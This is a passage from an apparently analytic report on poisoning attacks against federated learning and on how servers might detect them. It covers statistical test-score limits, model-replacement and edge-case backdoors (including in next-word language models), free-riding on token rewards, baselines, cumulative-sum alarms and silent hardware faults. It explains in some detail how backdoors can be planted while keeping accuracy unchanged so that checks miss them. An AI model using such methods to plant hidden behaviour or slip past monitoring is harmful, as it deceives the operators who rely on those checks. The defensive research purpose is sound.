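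This is a practical concern for open networks. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 1.2-billion-parameter language model over 20,000 rounds on a network that anyone with an internet connection could join. Peers were paid in tokens of real value according to how useful their updates were. Since peers could see each other's updates, one could copy another's and submit it before the deadline. A peer could also register several times and send the same update under each name. Lidin and colleagues warn that faulty updates may even come from peers acting in good faith who are experimenting with ways to earn more.

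A copied update cheats whoever is paying but may do the model little harm, since the original was presumably useful. Random noise is worse for the model, and *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a client could earn by submitting it. Thirty clients trained a small MNIST classifier for 20 rounds, with ten clients in each round. The server scored each update by how closely its direction matched the average of all ten. One scheme paid clients in proportion to their scores, and another kept the scores private and paid the same amount to every client who scored above a threshold.

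Noise ought to score close to zero, because a random direction in a model with many parameters is nearly at right angles to any other. But the noise is also part of the average, so it partly resembles the average. Its score is roughly

|v| / (n · |ū|)

where |v| is the length of the noise, |ū| is the length of the average and n is the number of clients in the round. As the model converges, honest updates shrink, and the average shrinks with them, while the noise stays as long as before. In round 2 the noise had length 2.10 and the average 1.73, which gives a score of 2.10 / (10 × 1.73), or 0.12. By round 10 the average had shrunk to 0.43 and the formula gives 0.49. The scores that Sendros and colleagues measured were 0.117 and 0.496.

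Under the threshold scheme, clients that sent noise began to qualify for payment. They received about 2.4 times the share of the reward that they did under the proportional scheme, and late in training a client that kept sending noise could receive most of it. Damage to the model was a by-product of this noise. In round 10, one client's noise contributed 0.21 (a tenth of its length of 2.10) to a combined update that was only 0.43 long.

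An attacker can earn more by registering fake clients. Suppose 20 honest clients average a score of 75, and an attacker registers ten fake ones that each score 50, the minimum to qualify for payment. Under Sendros and colleagues' formulas, the attacker would receive a quarter of the money if payments were proportional to scores, and a third if every qualifying client received the same amount.

A better payment rule can remove the incentive. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) proposes paying each client according to how well its updates agree with those of its peers. In tests on language models, updates consisting of zeros or random numbers earned nothing on average, reversed updates earned negative rewards, and no kind of cheating paid better than honesty. A client whose update was only half honest received about a quarter of the full reward.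 Rules like this discourage people who want the payments, but not a rival or saboteur who expects to gain in some other way.

### What the attack costs

Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that the usual attacks in research papers would be worth their cost against a large network of phones. They put the price of a cheap phone at about $25, and the attacker must also break into its software to send false updates. Some of the best-known attacks assume that up to a quarter of the clients are malicious. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter would be 250 million phones, costing over $6 billion.

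An attacker could instead rent or build a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. The botnet would have to evade antimalware software and Android's security checks. The attacker might also need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app and its training tasks changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that people with such skills and access could steal passwords, or make money from advertising fraud, bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a large share of its users more easily, but could probably also take over the server, and would then not need false updates.

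They therefore regard much smaller shares of malicious clients as realistic, up to about 0.1% for data poisoning and about 0.01% for model poisoning. The limit for model poisoning is lower because it requires breaking into the phone's software. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they were well placed to judge but also had a stake in the answer. The table shows the accuracy they measured at these shares when the server used the plain average. Purchase is a set of shopping records.

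| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust, because the model still converges to high accuracy. That seems generous, since model poisoning by one client in 10,000 lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 10 points in their experiments, and they call a loss of three to seven points significant when they discuss competitors. A rival could thus get what it wanted from a server that only averages. It would get much less from a server with a robust aggregation rule, where accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings even with 1% of the clients malicious.

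The cost also depends heavily on the network's size. For Gboard, 0.01% of the clients is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million at $25 each, which a large company or a government could afford. For an app with a million users, it is 100 phones, or $2,500. Small federations are therefore much cheaper to attack, although the attacker usually has less to gain.

The attacker may not need real phones. Xie, Fang and Gong note that a laptop can simulate Android phones, which would make each extra client very cheap. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a company's existing security will keep out fake clients, and argue that a company whose system lets in millions of fake accounts should fix that before it deploys federated learning. The two groups expect very different numbers of malicious clients, largely because of this assumption. It clearly does not hold for a network that anyone can join. Lidin and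 colleagues instead try to make extra identities unprofitable by squaring the peers' scores before dividing the rewards, so that one peer with a score of 2 earns twice as much as two peers with a score of 1 each.

### Known incidents

There seems to be no public record of a convergence-prevention attack on a deployed federated system. The real poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues list involved Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from what the public sent them. They consider real-world poisoning difficult because the attacker needs some control over the training. They also note that attacks on the accuracy of federated models usually require control of a large percentage of the clients.

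Open networks may provide the closest thing to evidence of a real attack. Lidin and colleagues report that scaling every update to the same length greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine peers. But some or all of these peers may have been faulty rather than malicious, so this does not prove there was an attack.

The lack of known cases suggests that few people have found the attack worthwhile so far. It is stronger evidence about attacks that make training collapse than about those that slightly reduce accuracy, which a company may not notice. Companies that do notice an attack may also choose not to report it.

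## Why does lost accuracy show when a backdoor does not?

A server will normally test its model whether or not it suspects an attack, because testing is how it learns whether the training has worked. The argument that convergence prevention is easy to notice relies on this routine test:

1. The server measures main-task accuracy on inputs that resemble the ones the model will meet in use.
2. A convergence-prevention attack succeeds only by making the model wrong on many such inputs. The more damage it does, the lower the score, so the attacker's success is itself the evidence.
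3. A backdoor attack succeeds by making the model wrong on inputs that carry the trigger. If the test set contains no such inputs, the attack can succeed completely and leave the score where it was.

The argument assumes that the attackers do not have the test inputs. If they did, they could in principle teach the model to get those inputs right and everything else wrong, so a public test set would be a poor choice. A low score also does not prove an attack, because the cause may be a software fault or badly chosen settings.

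### How much a test score can reveal

A test score is an estimate, since the server tests the model on a sample of all possible inputs. If the model is right on a fraction p of inputs and the server tests N of them at random, the typical sampling error, or standard error, is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

With an accuracy of 85% and 10,000 test inputs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 10,000), or about 0.36 percentage points. If an attack lowers accuracy to 82%, the score will be about eight standard errors below a known baseline, which would almost never happen by chance. If the server estimated its baseline by testing an earlier model on another 10,000 inputs, the baseline has sampling error too, but the gap is still more than five standard errors.

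The expected drop in accuracy from a backdoor depends on how often its trigger occurs in the test set. The figures below assume that the backdoor always works and that the model would otherwise have got 85% of the affected inputs right.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Number among 10,000 test inputs | Expected loss of accuracy | Loss in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
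| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.0085 points | 0.02 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.085 points | 0.24 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.85 points | 2.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 8.5 points | 24 |

The server can therefore begin to detect a backdoor from the score when about one input in 100 carries the trigger. A larger test set helps, but quadrupling its size only halves the standard error. The server would need about 70 million test inputs for a trigger that occurs in one input in 10,000 to lower the score by two standard errors.

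If the server knew the trigger, it would need very few test inputs to detect a backdoor. On 50 inputs that contain the trigger, a clean model with 85% accuracy would get seven or eight wrong, while a backdoored model would get nearly all of them wrong. But it is hard for the server to choose those inputs without knowing the trigger.

### Noticing in time

Vassilev and colleagues use the same reasoning when they say that availability poisoning is usually detectable from standard performance metrics. This is a general observation, and they give no detection rates.

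Accuracy is a bad metric to rely on for some models. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a fraud detector that labels every payment legitimate is still 99.9% accurate, but its recall, the share of frauds it catches, is zero. An attack on such a model could be very effective and barely change its accuracy, so the server has to watch recall as well.

Vassilev and colleagues caution that finding the attack during testing or deployment may be less desirable than preventing it, so many defences try to make the training itself robust. In a federation of phones, for example, training can run for days before the engineers test the model. If it then scores badly, that time has been wasted, and if the model is already in use, its users have met the errors first.

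A server that tests every round and keeps the best version, as in Baruch and colleagues' set-up, would notice lost accuracy much sooner. A convergence-prevention attack that begins late in training could do little harm, since the server would still have a good version from before the attack. Keeping the best version offers no such protection against a backdoor, because the best-scoring version may well contain it.

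### Changing a model without changing its score

It may seem odd that an attacker can alter a model's behaviour and leave its accuracy alone. A very small model shows how this is possible. Suppose it measures two things in a picture: a, how birdlike the main shape is, and b, how strongly a white square appears in one corner. It computes

a + 0 × b

and answers "bird" if the result is above 1. An attacker changes the weight on b from 0 to 10. Ordinary pictures have no white square, so b is zero and the result is exactly what it was before. A picture with the square has b = 1, and the model calls it a bird whatever else it shows. To make the model fail on ordinary pictures, the attacker would have to change the weight on a, and the test score would change with it.

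Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, proved that larger networks can have the same kind of slack. Their proof starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model misreads them. If a model is open to these, then under certain conditions there is also a change to the parameters of one layer that makes the model misread the unaltered inputs. The layer's response to every ordinary input stays exactly the same. The size of this change need be no more than

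ε√k / ρ

where ε is the size of the alteration that would have fooled the model, k is the number of backdoor inputs, and ρ measures how distinct the layer's responses to different inputs are.

The theorem applies only if no input's response is a weighted sum of the other inputs' responses, so the layer needs at least as many units as there are inputs to consider. To guarantee an unchanged score on 10,000 test images this way, a network would need a layer more than 10,000 units wide. The theorem shows that a perfectly hidden backdoor can exist, but many practical models will not meet its conditions.

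Experiments suggest that ordinary models have plenty of spare capacity for a backdoor. Wang and colleagues planted the same backdoor in narrower and wider versions of an image classifier, and in several sizes of a model that classifies tweets as positive or negative. The larger versions learned the backdoor more easily. A server could use a smaller model to leave less room for a backdoor, but the smaller models were also worse at their main tasks.

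*On Provable Backdoor Defense in Collaborative Learning* (Qiao, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes the backdoor as a side task that the model learns alongside its main one. On this view, a proof that training converges despite false updates does not rule out a backdoor, since the model can converge on the main task and learn the side task too.

### The backdoors of 2019

*A Little Is Enough* tests both backdoors and the convergence-prevention attack described earlier, which allows a rough comparison. Baruch and colleagues again used 51 workers, 12 of them corrupt. The corrupt workers trained the model to respond to a trigger while penalising large departures from the other workers' parameters. They then kept every parameter within 0.2σ of the mean, compared with 1σ or 1.5σ in the convergence-prevention attacks.

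The trigger was a five-by-five block of pixels at full brightness in the upper left corner of the image. In each round, the attacker added it to 1,000 random images and labelled them all class 0. Baruch and colleagues then measured accuracy on ordinary images and the attack success rate on a separate set of images with the block.

| Rule | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR10 accuracy | MNIST attack success | CIFAR10 attack success |
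|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1% | 59.6% | None | None |
| Average | 96.0% | 59.1% | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3% | 55.6% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 95.2% | 52.5% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 51.9% | 99.9% | 84.3% |

On MNIST with the trimmed mean, the attacker gained complete control over images with the block, while accuracy fell by 0.8 points. Few people would worry about a loss that small, although it is detectable. On MNIST's standard test set of 10,000 images, the standard error at 96.1% accuracy is 0.19 points, so the loss is about four standard errors.

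The CIFAR10 results fit the usual contrast less well. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points with the trimmed mean and by 7.7 points with Bulyan. CIFAR10's standard test set has 10,000 images, so the standard error is 0.49 points and the trimmed-mean loss is about eight standard errors, as in the example of a fall from 85% to 82%. A server with a known baseline accuracy would detect both losses. Baruch and colleagues call the drop "probably unsuspicious" only for a server that is training for a new task and has no expected accuracy for comparison.

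Both attacks reduce accuracy here, but by different amounts. In the convergence-prevention experiment on CIFAR10, a server using the trimmed mean lost about 27 points of accuracy, ending at roughly 33%. The backdoor reduced accuracy by about a seventh as much, with slightly more corrupt workers.

The backdoor itself may reduce accuracy by even less. For MNIST, the unattacked figure comes from a run with the plain average and no defence, and the same is probably true of CIFAR10. The trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan can each lower accuracy even when nobody attacks, and there is no unattacked run with these rules to compare against. Some of the 4.0 points may therefore be due to the trimmed mean. In that case, a server that had always used the trimmed mean would have a lower baseline and see a smaller drop.

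Plain averaging diluted the backdoor. The 7.3% attack success on CIFAR10 does not show that the backdoor worked, since about a tenth of the images belong to class 0 anyway. But when Baruch and colleagues ran a stronger version of the attack on MNIST, the averaged model had 95.6% accuracy and the attack succeeded 100% of the time.

They also tried a backdoor with no added mark, in which the model had to mislabel one particular training image. On CIFAR10, accuracy fell to 57.9% with the trimmed mean and 54.2% with Bulyan. The model gave the attacker's label more than 95% of the time during training, including when its accuracy peaked. The server keeps the most accurate version of the model, so it would have kept a backdoored one.

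The published version of the paper adds CIFAR100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. According to its abstract, Baruch and colleagues could plant backdoors there only with some loss of accuracy. They had already suggested that their simple CIFAR10 network struggled to converge even without a backdoor, whereas their MNIST network had spare capacity. A model that can barely manage its main task will probably do worse at it when it must also learn a backdoor.

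### Replacing the model in a single round

A backdoor attacker may need only one client in one round. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues showed this in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) with an attack they call model replacement. The attacker trains the current shared model on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, producing a model that does the main task well and also contains the backdoor. The attacker then makes the server adopt this model.

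The method is the same algebra that lets one client dictate an average. In these experiments the server added up the updates from the m clients in a round and divided by 100:

θ_new = θ + (u₁ + … + uₘ) / 100

An attacker who wants to replace the shared model's parameters θ with its own parameters X sends the update 100 × (X − θ). The server divides the sum of the updates by 100, so the new shared model is X plus a hundredth of the sum of everyone else's updates. Late in training the honest updates mostly cancel out, so the result is very nearly X. X passes the server's next test because it is a good model apart from the backdoor. A convergence-prevention attacker could install a useless model the same way, but that test would reveal its low accuracy.

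Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on two tasks:

- *Images.* A hundred clients with heterogeneous data trained a CIFAR10 classifier, with ten clients in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes.
- *Words.* About 83,000 Reddit users, each standing for one client, trained a model to predict the next word, with 100 clients in each round. The attacker wanted it to finish chosen sentences with chosen words, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

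When the server picked one malicious client in one round, accuracy on the backdoor task immediately rose to almost 100%, then gradually declined. Accuracy on the main task did not fall. A client that only poisoned its training data, without enlarging its update, failed to plant the backdoor in one round.

The test score did not move because the image triggers are rare. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found 30 green cars in CIFAR10, which has tens of thousands of images. At that rate, a test set of 10,000 images would contain five or six. If the model labeled all of them as birds, accuracy would fall by at most 0.06 percentage points, or a sixth of a standard error at 85% accuracy. Even accuracy on cars alone would hardly change, since about 1,000 of the test images show cars.

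In the word predictor, the attacker planted ten backdoors at once. The model immediately reached at least 90% accuracy on each of them, and its main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%, a drop that Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider negligible compared with its normal fluctuations. They also report that using the median instead of the average lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attack. A server choosing by test score alone would therefore pick the averaged model with ten backdoors over the clean model trained with the median.

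An attacker with several clients gets more chances to renew the backdoor. In the word task, controlling eight clients, or 0.01% of the total, was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds, far above the 20% or so that such models reach on ordinary words. Data poisoning needed many more clients, but the paper is inconsistent about the number, giving 400 in one place and 2.5% of all clients, about 2,000, in another. On CIFAR10, model replacement with 1% of the clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%.

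Some backdoors also reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a pattern of pixels as the trigger, they needed far more ordinary images in the attacker's training data. Otherwise the model classified most images as birds, which a routine test would catch. To stay hidden, the attacker must keep the model accurate on its main task, which takes suitable data and some skill.

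Model replacement can also be detected without the test score, because a server that can inspect individual updates will easily notice one that is 100 times its normal length. Secure aggregation prevents this inspection. Wang and colleagues add that model replacement requires the shared model to be close to convergence and the attacker to know some details of the system, such as the number of clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues likewise found that the model soon forgot backdoors from very early rounds, when honest updates were still large and all pointed in similar directions.

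### Rare but natural inputs

A trigger that is rare in the test set is probably rare in honest clients' data too, which helps the backdoor last. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, the striped-wall backdoor (12 images) worked better than the green-car backdoor (30 images). They think honest training was more likely to overwrite the green-car backdoor because honest clients' data resembled the green cars more closely. Backdoors triggered by common sentences also faded sooner than those triggered by unusual ones.

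Wang and colleagues built an attack around this, called the edge-case backdoor. It targets inputs that are natural and look easy to classify, but are so rare that they are unlikely to appear in the training or test data. Formally, every backdoor input must have a probability of at most p, where p is small and above zero. Wang and colleagues exclude inputs with a probability of exactly zero, because a system can more easily recognise an input that does not belong to its task. *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks on federated learning published in 2025, still lists edge-case attacks and model replacement among the main types.

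They tested the attack on five tasks:

| Main task | Backdoor inputs | What the attacker teaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 images | Southwest Airlines planes | They are trucks |
| Handwritten digits | Sevens from old Swedish church records | They are ones |
| ImageNet, a large image collection | People in traditional Cretan costume | An unrelated label |
| Judging the mood of tweets | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | It is negative |
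| Predicting the next word | Sentences about Athens | To finish them unfavourably |

CIFAR10 has many aeroplanes but none in Southwest's colours, so a model with this backdoor can classify every aeroplane in the test set correctly. Wang and colleagues measured whether the attack had worked by using 196 test images, which they made by rotating only 49 photographs of Southwest planes. A server's operator would not know to test for those planes.

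The attack succeeded when 0.5–1% of the clients were malicious, and it did not always require false updates. When the server averaged the updates, clients could plant the backdoor over many rounds by training on mislabelled Southwest planes mixed with ordinary images. Earlier work had found data poisoning weak in federated learning because honest clients dilute it and the model forgets the backdoor, but here the honest clients had no Southwest planes to correct the model with.

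To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues gave some of the rare inputs, with correct labels, to honest clients. In all five tasks, the backdoor weakened as honest clients held a larger share of these inputs, though it was still fairly strong when they held half. A varied population of honest clients therefore gives a server some natural protection, but only against triggers that those clients encounter.

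Rarity also limits what the attacker gains. Wang and colleagues do not expect such backdoors to be triggered often or to affect many users, but they worry that the errors would fall on small groups, such as people with unusual handwriting or dress. Main-task accuracy is a poor measure of this harm because it counts every test input equally. If a group supplies one test input in 1,000, a model can get every one of that group's inputs wrong and lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

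Attackers who want to use the backdoor themselves can avoid the limit by choosing a trigger they control. It could be an unusual pair of glasses that never appears in the test set but that the attacker can put on at any time. The trigger could also be something common where the attacker wants the backdoor to work and rare elsewhere. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who makes cars read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker would not need to touch the billboards or the cars' cameras, and few test sets for road signs would include that advertisement.

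### Searching for an unknown trigger

A server that suspects a backdoor could search beyond its test set for inputs on which the model behaves oddly, but a result by Wang and colleagues suggests that this would be difficult. They prove that deciding whether a neural network agrees with a given correct function on every possible input is NP-hard, so a fast method that worked in all cases would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

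The result concerns the worst case and does not quite match the server's problem, which is to detect whether someone planted a particular group of mistakes. Every real classifier disagrees with the correct function on some inputs, even if nobody has attacked it. On the other hand, the proof assumes that the server can look up the correct answer to any input, which a real server cannot do.

The second reason is that a backdoor can occupy a tiny region of the input space, with nothing around it to guide a search. Take images with n pixels, each with a random brightness between 0 and 1, and suppose that two models give the same constant output unless the average brightness is above 0.75. The probability that a random image falls in that region is at most e^(−n/8). For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, this is less than 1 in 10⁴². Many search methods follow the gradient, changing the input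 step by step in whichever direction alters the output most. Outside the bright region the gradient is zero, so these methods have no direction to follow.

Wang and colleagues set the threshold at an average brightness of 0.5 in their proof sketch, which must be a slip, since half of all random images are brighter than that. The argument works with any higher fixed threshold. But the example is artificial, because real photographs are not random pixels, and a model trained on them is unlikely to be perfectly flat around a backdoor.

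Some practical tools search for backdoors by reconstructing the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that these tools generally assume a fixed pattern, so a trigger such as a green car or a striped wall poses a problem for them. They also cite a proof that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data. For example, a classifier may link striped walls with birds because an attacker taught it to, or because a client photographed many birds in front of striped walls.

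## How much accuracy can be lost without the server noticing?

A three-point drop in accuracy should be obvious on a test set of 10,000 inputs if whoever runs the server knows what the accuracy would have been without the attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues give a FEMNIST example in which the provider doesn't know this and accepts 78–82% instead of 85%. They expect such attacks to go undetected for a long time because the provider lacks reliable benchmarks for its particular application.

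A better test would not help this provider. At 80% accuracy, 10,000 test inputs give a standard error of 0.4 points, so the provider already knows quite precisely how good its model is. With a million inputs the standard error would be 0.04 points, and the provider would still have no idea that 85% had been possible. It lacks a baseline. If the test score has standard error s₁ and the provider's estimate of the baseline has standard error s₂, the smallest loss that stands out from chance by two standard errors is

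2 × √(s₁² + s₂²)

With s₁ at 0.4 points and s₂ at 1 point, this is 2.2 points. If the baseline is little more than a guess, with s₂ at 5 points, it rises to 10 points, and enlarging the test set makes almost no difference. A collapse is obvious in either case, because random guessing among FEMNIST's 62 classes scores under 2%, and any engineer would expect far more.

There is no published baseline that gives the accuracy to expect on a new federated task. In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier experiments and found that final accuracy varies markedly between datasets even when the model and its settings stay the same. They report that there is no agreed way to use the characteristics of the data to predict how training will go.

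### Where a baseline can come from

The cheapest baseline is an earlier model for the same task, since the provider has already paid for it. But if the same attackers took part in training the earlier model, both models may be equally inaccurate. If the new model is supposed to be better than the old one, the provider also has to estimate how much better it should be.

Hugging Face, a company that publishes open AI models, did find a hidden fault by comparing a model with an earlier one. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model with 3 billion parameters. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the model was still below expectations after 1 trillion tokens (fragments of words) because of a small programming error. Processors that should each have started from a different random seed had all started from the same one, and the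 team had to start the run over. A commentary, *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, adds that the team caught the error only by comparing the model with a smaller, older one. Like the provider's model in the FEMNIST example, the model had kept learning, but less well than it should have.

A provider without an earlier model could train a small one itself on data it trusts, but it would have to collect and label that data, which federated learning is meant to avoid. The small model's accuracy would also be only a lower bound on what the federated model should reach, because a model trained on less data should do worse. If the small model reaches 76%, a federated model at 80% looks like a success even if it could have reached 85%.

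The server could also repeat the training without some of the clients. Ten hospitals could train ten more models, leaving out a different hospital each time, which would take about ten times the original computation. If one of these models did much better than the original, the original model's accuracy was too low. With a million phones, leaving out a random half would not help, because the remaining half would contain about the same share of attackers.

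Accuracy also varies between repeat runs for ordinary reasons. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model on several sets of multiple-choice questions, twice per set, changing only the order of the training examples. On the three sets below, the two runs' accuracies differed by 1.3 to 2.5 points.

| Question set | First order | Second order |
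|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 89.5% |
| MathQA | 37.2% | 38.8% |
| OpenbookQA | 83.8% | 86.3% |

A provider would therefore need several repeats to recognise a loss of two or three points. A data centre operator can avoid this problem because it holds the training data. It can fix every source of randomness, run the same computation on two machines and require results that match to the last bit. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixing the randomness had no measurable effect on training speed at ByteDance. Duplicating the computation does take time, so an operator would probably check only part of the work.

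### Predicting the loss from smaller runs

Engineers also compare a run's learning curve, which is its accuracy or loss over the course of training, with the curve they expect. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and for a language model it measures how badly the model predicts the next token. These comparisons are often informal. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people use vague criteria to judge whether a run has recovered from a sudden jump in loss or needs restarting.

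Bergsma and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras derive the expected curve from smaller models. They build on a regularity that Qiu and colleagues described in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025). Models of very different sizes follow nearly the same curve when each model's loss is divided by its final loss and plotted against the fraction of training completed. Bergsma and colleagues found that language models do this only if they have the same number of training tokens per parameter, the same learning-rate schedule, and the same share of the run over which the training algorithm averages its past updates.

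The final loss is unknown during a run, so Bergsma and colleagues choose the divisor that best fits the new curve to the small model's curve between 25% and 50% of the way through training, and then watch for departures from that curve.

This worked on a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The smoothed loss curve showed a rise only when the run was over 90% complete, but comparing it with the curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed the trouble from about 60%. At 234 tokens per parameter, that is roughly 126 billion tokens earlier. The earlier date also helped the team find the cause, because it coincided with a restart on a different allocation of computers, which had exposed a numerical bug that appeared only with certain batch sizes. After the team fixed the bug and resumed from a point before the divergence, the run followed the expected curve closely.

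Training such a baseline takes fairly little compute. A model a tenth of the size also needs a tenth of the data, so training it takes about a hundredth of the compute. By the same rule, the 500-million-parameter model took about 8% as much compute as the larger one.

It would be less reliable against an attacker. If an attack raised the loss by the same proportion from the first round, the fitted divisor would rise by that proportion too, and the adjusted curve would look normal. Bergsma and colleagues also considered extrapolating the final loss from smaller models, which would not have this weakness. Either way, the smaller runs have to be free of attackers. A company training on its own machines can ensure this, but a federation of phones would need a set of trusted phones. The server must also measure the loss itself, since malicious clients could report a false one.

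### A loss too small to see in any one round

Even with a good baseline, a server can miss a slow attack. Suppose a model has levelled off at 85% accuracy, and its test score varies between rounds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Attackers then lower its true accuracy by 0.05 points per round, which adds up to 3 points after 60 rounds.

An alarm that compares each score with the previous one will probably miss this loss. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2, or 0.57 points, which is more than ten times the loss per round. If the alarm goes off at a drop of three standard deviations (1.7 points), the attack raises the chance of an alarm in any one round only from 0.13% to 0.18%.

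Over a longer period the loss accumulates and the noise does not. The score after 60 rounds is about 3 points below the score at the start, but the comparison still involves only two noisy scores, so the drop is over five standard deviations. The server can react much sooner if it keeps a running total of the shortfalls, a method that statisticians call a cumulative sum test:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (85 − xₜ) − 0.2)

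Here xₜ is the score in round t, and the total S starts at zero. The server subtracts 0.2 each round so that ordinary fluctuations do not build up, and it raises the alarm when the total passes 2. Without noise, the total begins to grow in round 5, when the shortfall is 0.25 points, and reaches 2.25 in round 13, when the model has lost 0.65 points.

The advantage is greatest when attackers remove a small amount of accuracy and then stop. The table compares three alarms for a steady loss of 0.3 points, assuming the fluctuations are independent and normally distributed.

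| Alarm goes off when | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One score is below 83.8% | 740 rounds | 82 rounds |
| The running total passes 2 | 940 rounds | 17 rounds |
| The running total passes 2.4 | 2,600 rounds | 21 rounds |

In a federation of phones that trains for 10,000 rounds, a limit of 2 would produce about 11 false alarms and a limit of 2.4 about four. The higher limit seems well worth a delay of four rounds, because false alarms can take a long time to investigate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that tracing each numerical fault in a large training run at Meta took from several hours to several days. A server that responded to alarms by excluding clients could also lose honest ones with unusual data.

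The 85 in the formula is a baseline that may go out of date. If the server recalculated it from recent rounds, a slow attack would lower the baseline along with the score. Early in training there is no stable baseline, because accuracy is still rising and an attack only slows the rise. The server would have to compare the scores with an expected learning curve. Attackers have good reason to start early, because a late attack does little harm if the server keeps its best version of the model.

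Experiments with hardware faults also suggest that the size of the first disturbance poorly predicts the final damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted some calculations in 1% of the training steps of two small language models. They first repeated the training without faults to see how much clean runs differ. For one model, the loss differed between clean runs by at most 0.0093 at any step, and by at most 0.0005 at the final step.

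Corrupting the calculations that determine which words the model attends to barely moved the loss at first but caused the largest deviation at the end. Many other corruptions caused a bigger jump that then faded. An alarm that responds only to jumps would therefore miss the more harmful faults while catching the less harmful ones. These faults were random, so the experiment does not show how well an attacker could exploit the difference.

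### Innocent causes

An accurate baseline can show that something has gone wrong, but many things other than an attack can lower a model's accuracy. In federated learning, one obvious possible cause is the clients' data. Nguyen and colleagues report that accuracy on CIFAR10 drops when clients hold different mixtures of classes. Training on FEMNIST is unstable even without attackers, because its writers have distinct handwriting and contribute very different amounts of data. A provider that saw 80% accuracy on FEMNIST could therefore attribute it to the data rather than an attack.

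Poor settings are another common cause. Qiu and colleagues found that settings that make a model only slightly worse can cause a visible mismatch between the curves of large and small models. Some departures do not indicate a fault. In Bergsma and colleagues' longest runs, the larger models drifted from the expected curve late in training because they improved unusually fast on their training data, while their loss on other text remained as expected.

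Silent data corruption, in which a processor returns a wrong result without an error message, may be the hardest cause to recognise. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, note that it can look like harmless numerical noise but can also cause loss spikes, divergence or stalled progress. A convergence-prevention attack could cause any of these problems.

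Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests for this kind of fault. They ran identical training on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. When they trained models from scratch, the loss was nearly identical on both, although the parameters gradually drifted apart. The results varied more when they adapted an existing model to CosmosQA. The loss spiked on three of the faulty machines. Two of these runs recovered and reached 90.3% accuracy, compared with 90.8% on the healthy machine. In the third, the spike came near the end of training, and the final model scored zero.

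Faults of this kind occur regularly in large training runs:

- At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues counted 37 interruptions due to numerical faults or silent corruption in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. They traced all 37 to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.
- At ByteDance, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours of training. Only three caused a visible failure. Their detector, which repeats suspicious calculations, slowed training by 0.86%.

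ByteDance would probably have missed the 15 incidents that caused no visible failure if it had relied on the loss curve, since ordinary fluctuations can hide such faults. Lei and colleagues do not report how much these incidents damaged, or would have damaged, the models.

Zheng and colleagues describe how symptoms can mislead engineers when they do appear. ByteDance's engineers started ten training runs from the same saved model. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the third or fourth. It spiked again in the fifth, sixth, eighth and ninth, at different points from before. A programming error would normally cause a spike at the same point each time, so the irregularity suggested faulty hardware, and the engineers took the affected machines out of service to confirm this. In other cases, engineers spent days or weeks looking for software bugs that did not exist.

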